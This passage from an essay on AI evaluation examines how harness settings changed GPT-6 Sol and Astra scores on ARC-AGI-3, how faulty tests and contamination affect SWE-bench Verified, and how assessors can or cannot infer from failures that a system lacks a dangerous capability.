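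OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra supported the same conclusion.

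The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest of six reasoning settings, 34 points more than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, it even scored higher at the setting called "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%).

ARC Prize measured the ability of Astra and its harness together. Astra with a different harness is a different system, with its own score. We can still ask how much each part contributes, and the Provider Adapter seems to contribute mainly memory. A pupil who can keep her working on the page, instead of rubbing it out after every line, has similar help, but she still has to do the sum.

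A harness can also contribute a strategy. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-designed harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score must have come from the designers' knowledge of the game. Testing the same harness on games its designers have never seen is therefore a good way to find out whether they, rather than the model, solved the problem.

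ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal set-up. Such comparisons should use the same harness for every model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% from a different harness against Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement on 7.8%.

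The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Similarly, the people in the grammar experiment that Lampinen criticised had practice that the models lacked. Both percentages depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so they are not the share of games won. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

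With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it wasn't just trying everything until something worked. ARC Prize goes further and describes the model's notes as compact symbolic models of the games. The notes record positions, rules and plans, but they could be accurate without being used. A tester could check whether they affect the moves by changing one control's recorded position and seeing if the model then clicked in the wrong place.

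ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent. It says the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and the change succeeds if it passes a set of automatic tests, so the score can be no more reliable than those tests.

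OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. Such a test might look for a function with a particular name that isn't in the instructions.

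A model that fails such a test may still have solved the problem. A pass can also be misleading, because the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that uses the unmentioned name may be recalling the published solution.

Adding 16 points to every model's score would overcorrect for this, because some correct solutions pass the faulty tests and models already get credit for part of that 16%. OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so its audit can't show how many of the usual successes came from memory. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. A high score still shows that a model can write changes that pass these tests, but it is doubtful evidence of how well the model would fix a bug that nobody has fixed before.

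### When can we say that a system can't?

A system that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under others, so one failure doesn't show that it lacks an ability. Anyone who decided in July that Sol couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have been relying partly on results from a harness that erased Sol's reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf's warning that failures can have causes other than a lack of ability applies here.

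A long run of failures under the same conditions doesn't settle whether a system can do a task either. If a system fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%. If the rate is 5%, someone who can let the system try 100 times and can recognise a success has a 99% chance of getting at least one. Whether it is useful to say "it can't do this" then depends on how much is lost when an attempt fails.

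People who assess whether an AI system is dangerous often can't test it on a whole dangerous task, because carrying out the task would do harm. They may instead test the task's components separately. Passing every component doesn't show that the system can do the whole task. Language models, for example, sometimes answer two simple questions correctly but get the combined question wrong. Assessors, however, usually want to argue that a system can't do the task because it fails one of the components.

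Failing a test of one step shows that a system can't do the whole task only if every way of doing the task requires the system to do that step itself. For example, a system that can't fill in a customs form might still send a parcel abroad by paying a courier to fill in the form.

Assuming that every step is necessary can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a task has five steps, and a system has a 90% chance of success on four of them and a 2% chance on the fifth. If all five are necessary and independent, its chance of completing the task is 1.3%. If another route avoids the difficult step and consists of two independent steps with a 60% chance each, its chance by that route is 36%. Further testing on the original five steps would not reveal the other route.

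An assessor could argue that a component is necessary if the description of the task includes it, as playing a whole sonata includes playing the first movement, or if the other steps need something that only this component can produce. If neither is true, she could ask people who didn't write the list of components to look for ways to do the task without it, including with help from other people and from tools. She could also give the system the result of the step it fails and test whether it can do the rest. If it can, that step may be the only obstacle, and the claim that the system can't do the task holds only as long as nobody helps with that step.

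An assessor can also argue without referring to components. METR had no robust measurement of Sol's time horizon, but it still doubted that Sol could fully automate AI research and development. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. This argument is sensible when progress is gradual, but weaker for abilities that improve suddenly. Some abilities do improve this way, as shown by the jump from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% on the same benchmark with the same harness.

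### Reporting one score

A useful report gives the reader enough information to see which conclusions a score supports. Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 might look like this:

| What to state | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Result | 62.7% on the Semi-Private set of games in September 2026, at a cost of about $26,000 |
| Conditions | Highest reasoning setting, with the Standard harness, which lets the model keep notes but not its hidden reasoning |
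| Success condition | Completing levels in few actions compared with a human baseline. The score is not the share of games won |
| Variations tried | Five lower reasoning settings gave 17.5% to 59.3%. With the Provider Adapter, the six settings gave 96.7% to 99.9% |
| Rival procedures excluded | Random play and exhaustive trial and error, which would take too many actions. Habits learned from similar games in training remain possible, and ARC Prize reports no test of whether changing the notes changes the moves |

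A reader could conclude from this that Astra can learn to play many games of this kind with either harness, but not that it has 62.7% of a capacity called reasoning. She could reasonably expect a different score if she changed what the model can remember.
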